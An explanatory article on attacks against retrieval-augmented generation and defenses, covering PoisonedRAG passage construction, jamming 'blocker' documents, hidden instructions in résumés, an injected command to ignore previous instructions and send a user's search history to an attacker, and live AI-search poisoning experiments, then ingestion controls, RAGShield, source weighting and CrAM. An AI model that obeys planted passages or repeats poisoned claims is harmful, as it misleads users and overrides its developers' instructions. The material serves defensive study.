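# Defending retrieval-augmented generation against poisoned and injected documents

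## How a planted document reaches the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions after receiving passages fetched from an outside collection of text, called the corpus. The corpus may be a company's internal files, a copy of Wikipedia or the open web. Developers use RAG because a model's parametric knowledge (what it learned in training) has gaps and goes out of date, and because models sometimes invent facts when they answer without retrieved text. Bing, Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity and ChatGPT search all use RAG. But it makes the answer depend on text that strangers wrote, so anyone who can get a passage into the corpus has a chance of changing the answer.

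### One query through the pipeline

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example query "What is the name of the highest mountain?" The corpus contains a correct passage that gives Mount Everest and a planted one that gives Mount Fuji.

Before anyone asks a question, the system ingests documents and cuts them into passages, a step called chunking. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) built one such corpus by cutting every article in a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into 100-word pieces, which gave about 21 million passages. Chunking can help an attacker because a paragraph slipped into a long, otherwise accurate article can become a passage made up almost entirely of planted text. An encoder, which is a small neural network, then turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers), so that passages with similar meanings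 have vectors that are close together.

When the query arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, compares it with the stored ones (usually by dot product or cosine similarity) and returns the k closest passages. This is called dense retrieval, and researchers commonly set k between 5 and 10. Suppose k is 5, and the retriever returns four passages on Everest and the one on Fuji. The attacker then controls k' = 1 of the five. Similarity measures how well a passage matches the topic of the query, and the Fuji passage is about the highest mountain just as much as the others are.

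Commercial AI search has more stages. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, describe how the system rewrites the user's question into search queries, a web-search engine fetches candidate pages, and a reranker scores those pages for relevance and credibility before the model sees any of them. The reranker can move the Fuji page down if its source looks weak, or up if it reads like a direct answer.

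The remaining passages go into the prompt. Xiang and colleagues write the last step as r = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ p₁ ⊕ … ⊕ pₖ), where i is the developer's instruction ("answer the query using the retrieved passages"), q is the query, p₁ to pₖ are the passages, r is the response, and ⊕ joins pieces of text end to end. The model receives a single piece of text, with no indication of who wrote which part unless the developer adds labels.

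### Getting retrieved and getting believed

Zou and colleagues formally define two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet. Under the retrieval condition, it must be among the k passages that the retriever returns for the target question. Under the generation condition, it must lead the model to the attacker's answer, which they test by showing the model that passage alone. Improving a passage for one condition can make it worse for the other. For example, a passage that only repeats the question is certain to look similar to it but contains no answer.

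Their attack, PoisonedRAG, gets around this by writing a separate piece of text for each condition and joining them, P = S ⊕ I. To write I, the false content, the attacker gives a language model the question and the desired answer and asks for a text of about 30 words that would produce that answer. They check whether it does and ask again if not. Two or three requests were usually enough. S gets the passage retrieved. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the question itself as S, since no text is more similar to the question. This practice later causes problems for anyone testing filters. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can instead adjust the words of S step by step to bring the whole passage's vector closer to the question's. In the running example, the simple version would be "What is the name of the highest mountain?" followed by two or three fluent sentences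 on Mount Fuji's record height.

Zou and colleagues planted five such passages per question in three corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages each, the ones that belong to the standard question sets Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. They attacked 100 questions from each. The attack success rate, meaning the share of targeted queries for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer, was 97%, 99% and 91% with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, and between 88% and 99% across eight models, all without access to the retriever. They also planted each half of the passage on its own, which shows that both conditions matter:

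| Planted text, five per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| The false text alone | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| An instruction naming the question and the answer | 62% | 93% | 71% |
| The question followed by the false text | 97% | 99% | 91% |

On HotpotQA, the retriever returned nearly all of the false texts even without the question added to the start. On the other two datasets, it returned less than half of them, and adding the question raised retrieval to a similar level.

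These figures come from a setting that favors the attacker. With five planted passages and k = 5, about 96% of the passages retrieved for Natural Questions were the attacker's, so the model saw almost no clean text. The attack succeeds less often as the share of clean passages grows, but at k = 50, when planted text made up about a tenth of what the model saw, it still worked on 41% of HotpotQA questions. The tests also used models from 2023, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

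Later attacks need fewer poisoned texts. *CorruptRAG*, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), uses only one per question, and works partly by presenting that text as a correction of older information. A defense that assumes the attacker needs a majority of the passages is therefore unreliable.

### What the attacker may want

The attack aim that researchers have studied most is making the system give a wrong answer the attacker chose, such as Fuji instead of Everest for the highest mountain. This includes commercial bias, where the system names a particular brand whenever someone asks for a recommendation, and financial disinformation, such as a false report that a company is going bankrupt.

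A second kind of attacker plants a passage containing an instruction to make the model do something the user never asked for. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a command to ignore all previous instructions and send the user's search history to the attacker's website. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never interacts with the model and relies on the application to add the text to the prompt.

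Some attackers only want to stop a system from answering. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed that one planted "blocker" document can make a system refuse to answer a chosen query, supposedly because it lacks information or because an answer would be unsafe or misleading. They call this jamming. A business might use it to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries, or a person with a criminal record might use it to keep news articles out of answers about them. These refusals are hard to recognize as attacks because models routinely refuse queries and a refusal contains no claim to check.

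The blocker has the same two-part shape as a PoisonedRAG passage, with the query in front to get it retrieved. For the second part, the attacker starts with 50 exclamation marks and changes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, querying the system after each change and keeping whichever version brings the response closest to a refusal. With four legitimate passages still in the prompt, the blocker stopped the system from answering between 28% and 73% of the queries it had answered before, depending on the model, the corpus and the type of refusal. Blockers built against one model worked at most 19% of the time on another. In a small test of ten queries run directly against commercial models, the attack jammed 10% on GPT-4o and 30% on both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Models that scored higher on existing safety tests tended to be easier to jam, which makes sense because the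 attack exploits a trained readiness to refuse.

The last aim is to make the attack act only on certain queries. An attacker can write a passage that the retriever returns only when a query contains a trigger word, such as a company's name. According to Shafran and colleagues' summary, Chaudhari and colleagues built such passages from three parts: text optimized to match the trigger word, text optimized to make the desired output likely, and a plain instruction. They needed full knowledge of both the retriever and the model. Attacks on a single question are almost as hard to notice. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that they had not targeted, the simple form of PoisonedRAG affected retrieval for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers, so an operator who monitors general answer quality would probably not notice the attack.

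### Why a false statement is harder to rule out than a command

Retrieved passages are there to supply information, so any command in one is out of place. A developer can set a rule that the model should never follow commands in passages, then train the model to keep to that rule or look for text that breaks it. Neither approach requires knowing whether a passage's claims are true. Shafran and colleagues report that their instruction-based blocker documents jammed up to 90% of queries on some models, but note that these attacks depend on the model obeying text regardless of its source.

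"The highest mountain is Mount Fuji" breaks no such rule. A model that repeats it is following the developer's instruction to answer from the passages. A true sentence would have the same form and the same role in the prompt, so the two can be told apart only by using other passages, the identity of the author, or what the model learned in training. Other passages do not always help. Xiang and colleagues observe that if honest, useful passages do not outnumber the malicious ones, a person relying only on the retrieved text could not find the right answer either. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), which tested ten filters against poisoned passages, excluded "the veracity of a fluent falsehood with legitimate provenance" from its scope.

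The instruction did worse on Natural Questions partly because the retriever returned it less often, so the table above does not prove that falsehoods also steer models better than commands do. On HotpotQA, where the retriever returned nearly every planted text of both types, the instruction succeeded 93% of the time and the falsehood 99%.

### What the attacker controls and knows

Attackers' access to the corpus varies. On the open web, an attacker can publish pages and use search-engine optimization to raise their ranking. Xiang and colleagues think k' will usually be small here, since an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results, and they test mainly one bad passage in ten. If the corpus is a wiki, the attacker can edit it. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that malicious edits could be present in 6.5% of Wikipedia documents when someone copies the site. Inside a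 company, the attacker may be an employee with write access, or a customer if the system indexes customer feedback. In nearly all of this research, the attacker can add and revise their own text but cannot delete or alter anyone else's.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters. This is realistic more often than it sounds because many products use publicly available retrievers, as Nvidia's ChatRTX does by default. Researchers use "black-box" to mean different things. In Zou and colleagues' black-box setting, the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever or the model. In the jamming study, the attacker does not know which models the system runs but can query it thousands of times while refining a single document, and knows the exact wording of the victim's query. Someone assessing a defense should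 also assume that the attacker has read about it. An attack designed with knowledge of the defense is called an adaptive attack, and many machine learning defenses that looked sound have failed against one.

### How researchers keep score

In a made-up test of 100 questions with k = 10, the system answers 70 correctly without any attack, so its clean accuracy is 70%. An attacker then plants one passage per question (k' = 1), and the system gives the attacker's answer to 30 questions, so the attack success rate is 30%. Of the other 70 responses, perhaps 55 are correct and 15 are refusals or unrelated mistakes. A system that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without an accuracy figure.

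The measured success rate also depends on the scoring rule. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response, so "Mount Everest, not Mount Fuji" would count as a success for an attacker promoting Mount Fuji. When they checked by hand, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

Accuracy under attack and attack success both depend on which attack the tester ran, and a stronger one may do more damage. Certified accuracy instead covers every attack of a given size. If the answers to 40 of the 100 questions provably stay correct whatever the attacker writes in one passage, certified accuracy at k' = 1 is 40%, and accuracy under any attack of that size is at least 40%.

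Evaluating a filter requires two more numbers, its miss rate and its false-positive rate. In the same test, the retriever returns 1,000 passages, 100 poisoned and 900 clean. If a filter lets through 20 of the poisoned passages, its miss rate is 20%. If it also removes 45 of the clean ones, its false-positive rate is only 5%, but more than a third of the passages it removes are clean.

### Planted text in live AI search

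Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tried the attack on his own reputation. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recounts being told that a blog post was enough to change what ChatGPT or Google's AI told people. He then posted an article about the technology journalists who were best at eating hot dogs, with results from a contest in South Dakota, on his little-visited personal website. The interviewer summarized the outcome by saying that he had hacked ChatGPT.

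Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports on US charges that an Oregon man and an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women, and that the man often posed as a San Francisco 49ers football player. According to Fortune (2026), the government dates the start of the scheme to February 2022. Some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up. According to the court document, search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a genuine 49ers player because of his false social media posts. He also appears to have shared a screenshot of a Google AI Overview that called him a wide receiver for the team. These are allegations, and it is unclear whether he meant to fool an AI system, but posts aimed at people seem to have been enough to do so.

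Two experiments from October 2026 suggest how often this works. Liu and colleagues invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web and posted about it on public platforms that AI search tools often cite. Eight of ten tools cited the posts within seven days. The researchers also paid $14 to a vendor of "generative engine optimization", which makes clients more visible in AI answers. The vendor published 13 posts on a made-up research topic, and one tool cited them within an hour, though this was a single purchase. Where the text appeared made a large difference. Forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress site received no citations in a week. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026), which appears to cover the same experiment, adds that posts on other topics mostly went uncited.

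In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page for each of 56 data voids, search topics on which little or no reliable material exists. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page appeared in 31% of responses, and in 42% when it was on a site of medium or high visibility. These figures include responses that cited the page with a warning, so they don't measure how often the models accepted its content. But warnings accompanied only 26.8% of the planted content that the models cited or used.

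Both experiments used subjects on which the attacker had little or no competition. A planted page naming Mount Fuji as the highest mountain would be less likely to be retrieved in live search, where many accurate pages on Everest compete for the same few places and the engine ranks pages on more than similarity. A company's private corpus may lack this protection, because it could easily hold only one or two genuine documents on a given question.

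## Controlling what enters the corpus

A retriever cannot return a passage that never entered the corpus, so the defender's first chance to act is at ingestion. Researchers have paid this stage little attention. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counted 64 papers mainly about attacks and only four mainly about keeping the corpus clean or repairing it. Two of those four are about tracing wrong answers back to their source, and the other two are about controlling what enters the corpus.

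### The checks in order

Defenders start by identifying who can write to the corpus. Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, an article on a Taiwanese developer site, lists common ways for poisoned documents to enter besides public uploads. Outside collaborators may be able to edit internal documents, a website may change hands while a crawler keeps copying it, and a data supplier may deliver a batch that nobody checks. A company that indexes its support tickets also in effect gives every customer write access. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security risks, warns about text planted in a "low-privilege but trusted channel" such as a support ticket or feedback form, as quoted in NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company.

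Next, the system has to authenticate the source using evidence from outside the document, because attackers write false credentials into the text. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a single document that gives a false account of why the accepted answer changed and cites several supposedly independent authorities. An attacker can easily write a passage that cites a new survey and three geographical societies in support of Mount Fuji. Better evidence would be a login, an encrypted connection to a known domain or a digital signature.

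A signed manifest helps detect tampering by listing the approved documents with a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The publisher signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but not create one. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a hash manifest on LightRAG, a system that gives the model both ordinary passages and descriptions from a graph of entities and their relationships. Excluding documents missing from the manifest was the most effective layer in the study and kept every poisoned passage out of the prompt. But the attacks that still succeeded all came through the graph descriptions, which the filter did not cover. In one test, wording from an unregistered document reached the prompt that way in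 14 of 16 measurable cases. The check therefore has to run before the system builds anything from a document. It also cannot distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment, which is what people consulting regulations need most.

Version history records who wrote each revision and whether anyone approved it. Eric shows why ingestion has to use that record. In a small demonstration, an approved refund policy gave customers 30 days, and an outside editor then published an unreviewed version that gave them 180. The indexing job always took the newest version that nobody had revoked and ignored its review status, so the 180-day policy went straight in. (Revoking it later had no effect on retrieval until someone rebuilt the index.)

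Quarantine would have stopped that edit. The operator keeps new material out of the searchable corpus until a reviewer approves it or a fixed time passes. The wait gives others a chance to notice a bad document, but it also delays every genuine update.

Reviewers can't see hidden text, so the system also has to remove it. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* gives the example of a résumé containing an instruction to recommend the candidate, written in white text on a white background. The recruiter sees an ordinary résumé, but the text extractor passes the instruction to the model. OWASP recommends extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden content.

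Duplicate detection limits how many copies of one text an attacker can place. Comparing hashes catches only identical copies, so an attacker can evade it by having a language model reword each one. Comparing meanings catches reworded copies but may also remove legitimate pages that agree with each other. Neither method helps against single-text attacks such as CorruptRAG.

### What OWASP recommends

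OWASP (2026) released its current list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models on August 3. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order, with data and model poisoning fifth and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, summarizes the ninth entry as covering six risks:

- leaks between tenants, meaning customers who share one database
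- reconstruction of a text from its vector
- poisoning at retrieval time
- jamming
- attempts to find out whether a particular document is in the corpus
- poisoning of caches and of duplicate detection itself

According to Eric, OWASP advises developers to put the tenant restriction in the search query and have the server verify it. A system that searches everything and then deletes other customers' results still ranks those documents alongside the customer's own before deleting them.

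The 2025 version of the entry calls for fine-grained access control, review of data combined from different sources, and logs of retrieval activity that nobody can alter. It also tells developers to audit the knowledge base regularly for hidden codes and poisoning, and to "accept data only from trusted and verified sources." It includes no measurements of how well these controls work. Readers may still come across this older text because OWASP's main page for the list had not yet switched to the newer version in August, according to Eric (2026) in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*.

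Eric also ran a small test of the tenant restriction with three invented refund policies. Another customer's policy ranked first without the restriction and disappeared from the results with it. But when the poisoned policy was already among the customer's own documents, the restriction didn't block it, and it outranked the genuine policy with a similarity of 0.78 against 0.72.

### RAGShield

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) treats document poisoning as a supply-chain attack, like the SolarWinds compromise, in which intruders put malicious code into a trusted company's software. Its design borrows from two standards. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets progressively stronger requirements for evidence of how software was built. C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches signed records to digital content. RAGShield treats each document as the software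 package and the government agency that publishes it as the builder.

When a document arrives, RAGShield first strips invisible characters, hidden layers and invisible web-page elements. It blocks the document if this removes more than 20% of the text and flags it if this removes more than 5%. These limits alone would not stop a short attack, because 200 hidden characters make up less than 5% of any document longer than 4,000 characters. The stripped version therefore has to be the one that enters the index.

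RAGShield then checks an attestation, A(d) = ⟨h, s, τ, k, t, σ⟩, where h is the hash of the cleaned text, s the source, τ the source's trust score, k the fingerprint of the signing key, t the time, and σ a signature over the hash, source and time. Suppose a mapping agency signs a page on Mount Everest. If someone changes "Everest" to "Fuji," RAGShield rejects the page because the hash no longer matches. It also rejects a new Fuji page that someone writes under the agency's name, because they lack the key to sign it.

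RAGShield still compares a new document with the existing corpus in three ways when the document has a valid signature. It flags the document as a possible contradiction if its vector is close to an authoritative document's but not nearly identical (a similarity between 0.55 and 0.92). It also flags a document that has too few close neighbors supporting it, or one that lies too far from the average vector for its topic. All three checks compare vectors, so they don't examine the documents' claims.

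After admitting a document, RAGShield tracks taint, a label for how far the system should distrust a piece of text. Each passage inherits its document's label, and a prompt made from several passages takes the worst label among them. A prompt made from four signed agency pages and one public comment therefore gets the comment's label, and so does the answer. Depending on the checks, the system serves the answer normally, serves it with a warning or refuses. RAGShield also uses the trust scores to rank passages.

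Patil defines four levels of attacker. T1 adds unsigned documents, and T2 adds documents with forged signatures. T3 is an insider who can sign documents properly. In a harder variant, T3 changes only a number, such as a $15,000 tax deduction to $15,500. T4 hides text inside a validly signed file. Patil also tests an adaptive insider, T5, who knows the defense, stays close to the wording of existing passages and plants fake corroboration.

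The test used 500 Wikipedia passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The table below shows attack success rates. RobustRAG, Xiang and colleagues' method, queries the model about each passage separately and combines the answers.

| Attacker | No defense | Signature and hidden-text checks only | Comparison checks only | Full RAGShield | RobustRAG (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, unsigned | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
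| T2, forged signature | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| T3, insider | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| T4, hidden text | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| T5, adaptive insider | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Signatures stopped all attacks by outsiders and none by insiders, as expected. But the comparison checks reduced attack success to 0.0% without signatures, and the simulated RobustRAG nearly matched them, so the experiment does not show that provenance improved the result. The attacks were also weak, succeeding on at most 26 of 200 questions against an undefended system, compared with about nine in ten for PoisonedRAG.

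Patil simulated the signatures with HMAC, in which the same secret key creates and verifies an authentication code, instead of using the public-key signatures in the design. The rival defenses were simplified reimplementations. RAGShield corrected all ten answers in a separate test of ten questions about government benefits and taxes, but the test did not run a deployed language model end to end. Patil designed a gradual path for sources that cannot yet sign documents but did not build it.

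RAGShield's false-positive rate was also 0.0%. The reported margin of error fits a count over the 200 questions, so the figure probably doesn't measure how many genuine new documents the checks would reject. A genuine amendment resembles the rule it changes and may have no corroboration yet, so it could trigger the same flags as a poisoned document.

Patil also offers a proof that if a share p of the documents has valid signatures and the attacker cannot forge them, attack success is at most (1 − p) times the undefended rate. This holds when p = 1, because nothing the attacker writes gets in. For lower values, the proof assumes that success falls in proportion to the unsigned share. PoisonedRAG is a counterexample, since five passages among millions were enough for the attack to succeed. They would fit in the unsigned 1% of a corpus that is 99% signed.

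### Signed and still false

A valid signature establishes who supplied a text and that nobody has changed it since, but the text can still be false, as three cases show.

The first is a compromised insider. In Patil's test, an insider replaced 20 existing documents with copies that each had one number changed, such as 1788 to 1789, and the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. RAGShield detected none of the changes because it runs its comparison checks only on new documents. Running them on every document would probably not have helped, since the altered passages had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals. This also casts doubt on Patil's claim that the checks catch a changed dollar amount in a new document. A threshold strict enough to reject the $15,500 page would probably reject the correct $15,000 page too. Patil proposes recording every document's hash at deployment and requiring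 a new attestation for any change. That would expose an edit made without one, but an insider who holds the signing key could sign the new version, so a second person should have to approve it.

In the second case, the source is genuine but wrong. If an agency raises a monthly benefit in January, last year's notice still has a valid signature but now gives the wrong amount. Checking new documents against the existing corpus can make this worse, because the system judges the correct notice against outdated ones. Patil measured a related effect by poisoning part of the corpus before turning RAGShield on. Attack success stayed at zero with 2% of the documents poisoned, rose to 5.7% at 5%, and leveled off at about 13% from 10% upward.

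The third case is a public wiki. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that Wikipedia releases copies of itself on a known schedule and processes the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can estimate when a given article will be copied and edit it just beforehand. Even if volunteers soon undo the edit, it remains in the copy and in any corpus built from that copy. Zou and colleagues cite this paper's estimate of 6.5% of documents. A signature on the download would only confirm that Wikipedia published the poisoned copy. Carlini and colleagues suggested randomizing the order of the articles or holding back recent edits until volunteers have time to review them. A RAG developer can do something similar by accepting only revisions that have survived for several days, although errors that no volunteer notices will also survive.

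### Company files and the open web

An allow-list, which admits only named sources, is practical for a company that answers questions from its own manuals and policies. The company knows who writes them, can require approval for changes, and loses little by excluding other sources. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists existing tools for keeping provenance records, including CycloneDX's machine-learning bill of materials, an inventory of a system's components. Patil estimates that checking a signed document takes about 6 milliseconds, or ten minutes for 100,000 documents. Getting publishers to sign their documents is harder. The US Government Publishing Office already signs Federal Register documents, but most government documents have no such system.

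On the open web, people search because they don't know which site has the answer, and an allow-list excludes most of the sites that might have it. An allow-list of popular domains would also have let through the planted posts that AI search tools cited in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because a domain name identifies the platform, not the person who posted. A list limited to publishers with editors would have excluded those posts, along with forum posts, small specialist sites and most firsthand accounts. A system using that list would often have nothing to retrieve for the data voids that Guerra and colleagues studied. Declining to answer may be acceptable for a medical question, but a general search product that did so routinely would lose much of its value.

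## Giving more weight to trusted sources

A system can give a forum post or a small specialist site a low source trust weight instead of excluding it. The source then counts for less than a national mapping agency when the system ranks passages or combines answers.

### Where the weight comes from

The simplest option is for the operator to set each source's weight by hand. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a reranker that multiplies each passage's similarity to the query by the weight of its source. In Eric's refund test, where the poisoned policy beat the genuine one by 0.78 to 0.72, weights of 0.9 for official policies and 0.6 for outside edits would have put the genuine policy ahead by 0.65 to 0.47. But someone has to judge every source, and in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024), Hwang, Park and colleagues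 point out that many sources are too obscure to have a reputation and that a good reputation doesn't guarantee accuracy.

On the web, a developer can use a page's search rank instead. Search engines rank pages partly by which other sites link to them, and have fought manipulation of their results for decades. A high rank therefore takes an attacker some effort to achieve, though it also reflects popularity and relevance.

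A system can also estimate reliability from agreement between documents. *CrEst* (2025) gives a retrieved document more credibility when the other retrieved documents support it. This can fail when most of the retrieved documents are unreliable, as they are in a PoisonedRAG attack.

The last option is to learn from checked answers. Kumar and Sahaym keep two running counts for each source, a for documents that a reviewer found to be poisoned and b for clean ones. The counts define a Beta posterior, a probability distribution over the share of the source's documents that are poisoned, and its mean, a/(a + b), serves as the estimate of that share. Suppose an operator expects one in ten documents from an unknown source to be poisoned and starts with a = 1 and b = 9. After 20 clean checks the estimate falls to 1/30, or about 3%, and one poisoned document then raises it to 2/31, or about 6%. Kumar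 and Sahaym also reduce the old counts with each new check, the clean count by 2% but the poisoned count by only 0.5%, so a poisoned document keeps the source's estimate higher for a long time.

### Five sources vote

Suppose a mapping agency is right 99% of the time, an encyclopedia 90%, and three travel blogs 60% each. They vote on whether Everest or Fuji is the highest mountain. If there are only two possible answers and the sources make mistakes independently, the best weight for a source with reliability r is its log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)). That gives the agency 4.60, the encyclopedia 2.20 and each blog 0.41. A source that is right half the time gets zero, because its vote carries no information.

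| Situation | Equal weights | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and encyclopedia say Everest, blogs say Fuji | Fuji, 3 to 2 | Everest, 6.79 to 1.22 |
| Same, but an attacker has made the agency say Fuji | Fuji, 4 to 1 | Fuji, 5.81 to 2.20 |
| Compromised agency says Fuji, all others say Everest | Everest, 4 to 1 | Fuji, 4.60 to 3.41 |

Weighting corrects the blogs' mistake, but it also lets one compromised source reverse the result. In the bottom row, the agency outvotes four correct sources, and equal weights would have given the right answer. If the operator capped every source's reliability at 95%, the agency's weight would be 2.94 and Everest would win.

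### Estimating reliability without checking facts

Hwang and colleagues built a system called RA-RAG that estimates the weights itself. It searches each source separately and asks the model to answer from that source's passages alone. It then groups answers with the same meaning, such as "November 2018" and "11/2018", and chooses the group with the largest total weight:

ŷ = argmaxᵤ Σᵢ vᵢ · 1(ŷᵢ = u)

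Here ŷᵢ is the answer from source i, vᵢ is that source's weight, and 1(ŷᵢ = u) equals 1 if the source gave answer u and 0 if it did not. To find the weights before deployment, RA-RAG uses a set of questions whose answers nobody has checked:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. Hold a weighted vote on each question and treat the winning answer as correct.
3. For each source, compute ŵᵢ, the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out "I don't know."
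4. Set vᵢ = Nŵᵢ − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

This weight rises linearly with reliability and cannot exceed N − 1, whereas log-odds grow without limit as reliability approaches 100%. With the five sources above, the agency would get 3.95, the encyclopedia 3.5 and each blog 2. The compromised agency could no longer outvote the other four, but it would still win if the blogs agreed with it.

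RA-RAG also has to avoid crediting sources for answers the model learned in training. In one test, Llama 3 8B answered 26% of questions correctly even when the retrieved passages were irrelevant. RA-RAG therefore runs a separate consistency check and changes an answer to "I don't know" if the passages don't support it, which cut the share of correct answers in that test to 4%.

For the main experiment, Hwang and colleagues built nine artificial sources, each with relevant documents for about 60% of the questions. Honest sources gave correct information 90% of the time and adversarial ones 10%. RA-RAG estimated the weights from 200 questions and answered 1,400 others. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B.

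| Adversarial sources, out of nine | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Vote with true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 67.6% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 45.7% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 20.1% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

With one adversary, the weights made no real difference. With seven, they raised accuracy by 23 points over equal votes, and RA-RAG did as well as a system that knew the true reliabilities. Two honest sources could prevail against seven adversaries because each adversary picked at random from nine wrong answers, so they rarely agreed. An attacker who controlled seven sources would make them all give the same wrong answer. They would usually win the first vote, and RA-RAG would then rate them as reliable and the honest sources as unreliable.

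Calling the model separately for every source takes a lot of compute, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and stops once it has usable answers from four. With 1,000 sources, this reduced the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to 8.7, compared with one call for ordinary RAG. Accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Hwang and colleagues also tried the estimate on real claims, using Google News to check statements by two politicians and posts by a breaking-news account on X. The estimated reliabilities for the politicians were 0.175 and 0.539, compared with 0.165 and 0.606 according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For the X account, the estimate was 0.660 and the true value was 0.738. Much-discussed political claims get plenty of news coverage, but Hwang and colleagues expect the method to struggle on specialized topics, where there is little to compare a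 claim with.

### Telling the model which passages to trust

Voting works best for short answers that a system can match. For longer answers, a developer can put all the passages in one prompt and make the model rely less on the doubtful ones.

*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces credibility-aware generation, which labels each passage as high, medium or low credibility. The label starts from the passage's relevance, drops if the passage is too old, and can't be higher than the source's rating. On 480 news questions where at least half of the articles were fake, adding the labels to the prompt without further training raised ChatGPT's score from 23% to 41% but lowered Llama 2 70B's from 43% to 28%. Pan and colleagues then trained models on about 15,000 labeled examples with explanations that referred to the labels. Their version of Mistral 7B scored 61%,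 compared with 32% for the standard instruction-following version given the same labels.

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changes the model's internal calculations instead, without further training. As a language model writes, components called attention heads determine how much it draws on each earlier word. CrAM multiplies the attention a head gives to a passage by the passage's credibility score, then rescales the results to add up to one. It does this only in the heads that contribute most to wrong answers. To find them, it makes one head at a time ignore a known false passage and measures how far the probability of the wrong answer falls. Adjusting every head worked much worse. The method needs access to the model's internals, so developers who use a model only through a company's interface can't apply it.

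CrAM first rescales the scores so that the highest in each set becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. The selected heads therefore ignore the lowest-scoring passage, even if every passage is clean and the scores barely differ.

Deng and colleagues tested CrAM with four Wikipedia passages and one false one. On Natural Questions, the false passage lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 33.1% to 16.0%, and CrAM raised it to 36.9%. CrAM could exceed the clean figure because some false passages named the correct answer in order to deny it. But this test gave every clean passage a score of 10 and every false one a score of 1. When GPT-3.5 assigned the scores, CrAM reached 30.7%, while deleting the low-scoring passages gave 26.6%. For Llama 2 13B, the two methods differed by only 1.4 points.

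An experiment in which the label reveals the poison measures how well a system uses a correct label, but not whether it can detect poison. The main CrAM result has this problem, and so does the fake-news test of credibility-aware generation, where Pan and colleagues rated every fake article's source as low. Kumar and Sahaym found the same flaw in their own test, where the source identities they had invented were enough to separate poisoned from clean documents perfectly. Adding source trust to their filter raised its ranking score in one test from 0.880 to 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they don't count this as detection.

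### SecureCollaRAG

In *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Web Conference 2026), Wang, He and colleagues train a network to produce the credibility scores. Their system, SecureCollaRAG, collects documents from several sources and builds a graph that links documents with similar content and categories. A graph neural network then scores each document's credibility from 0 to 1, using the document's own features and its neighbors in the graph. The features include length, keywords, emotional tone, number of connections and the source's past reliability. A language model checks borderline documents for violations of common sense, and the network scores them again. The answering model receives only documents that score above a threshold.

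After each query, SecureCollaRAG updates the reliability ρ of every source:

ρ(new) = β · ρ(old) + (1 − β) · (average credibility of the source's documents)

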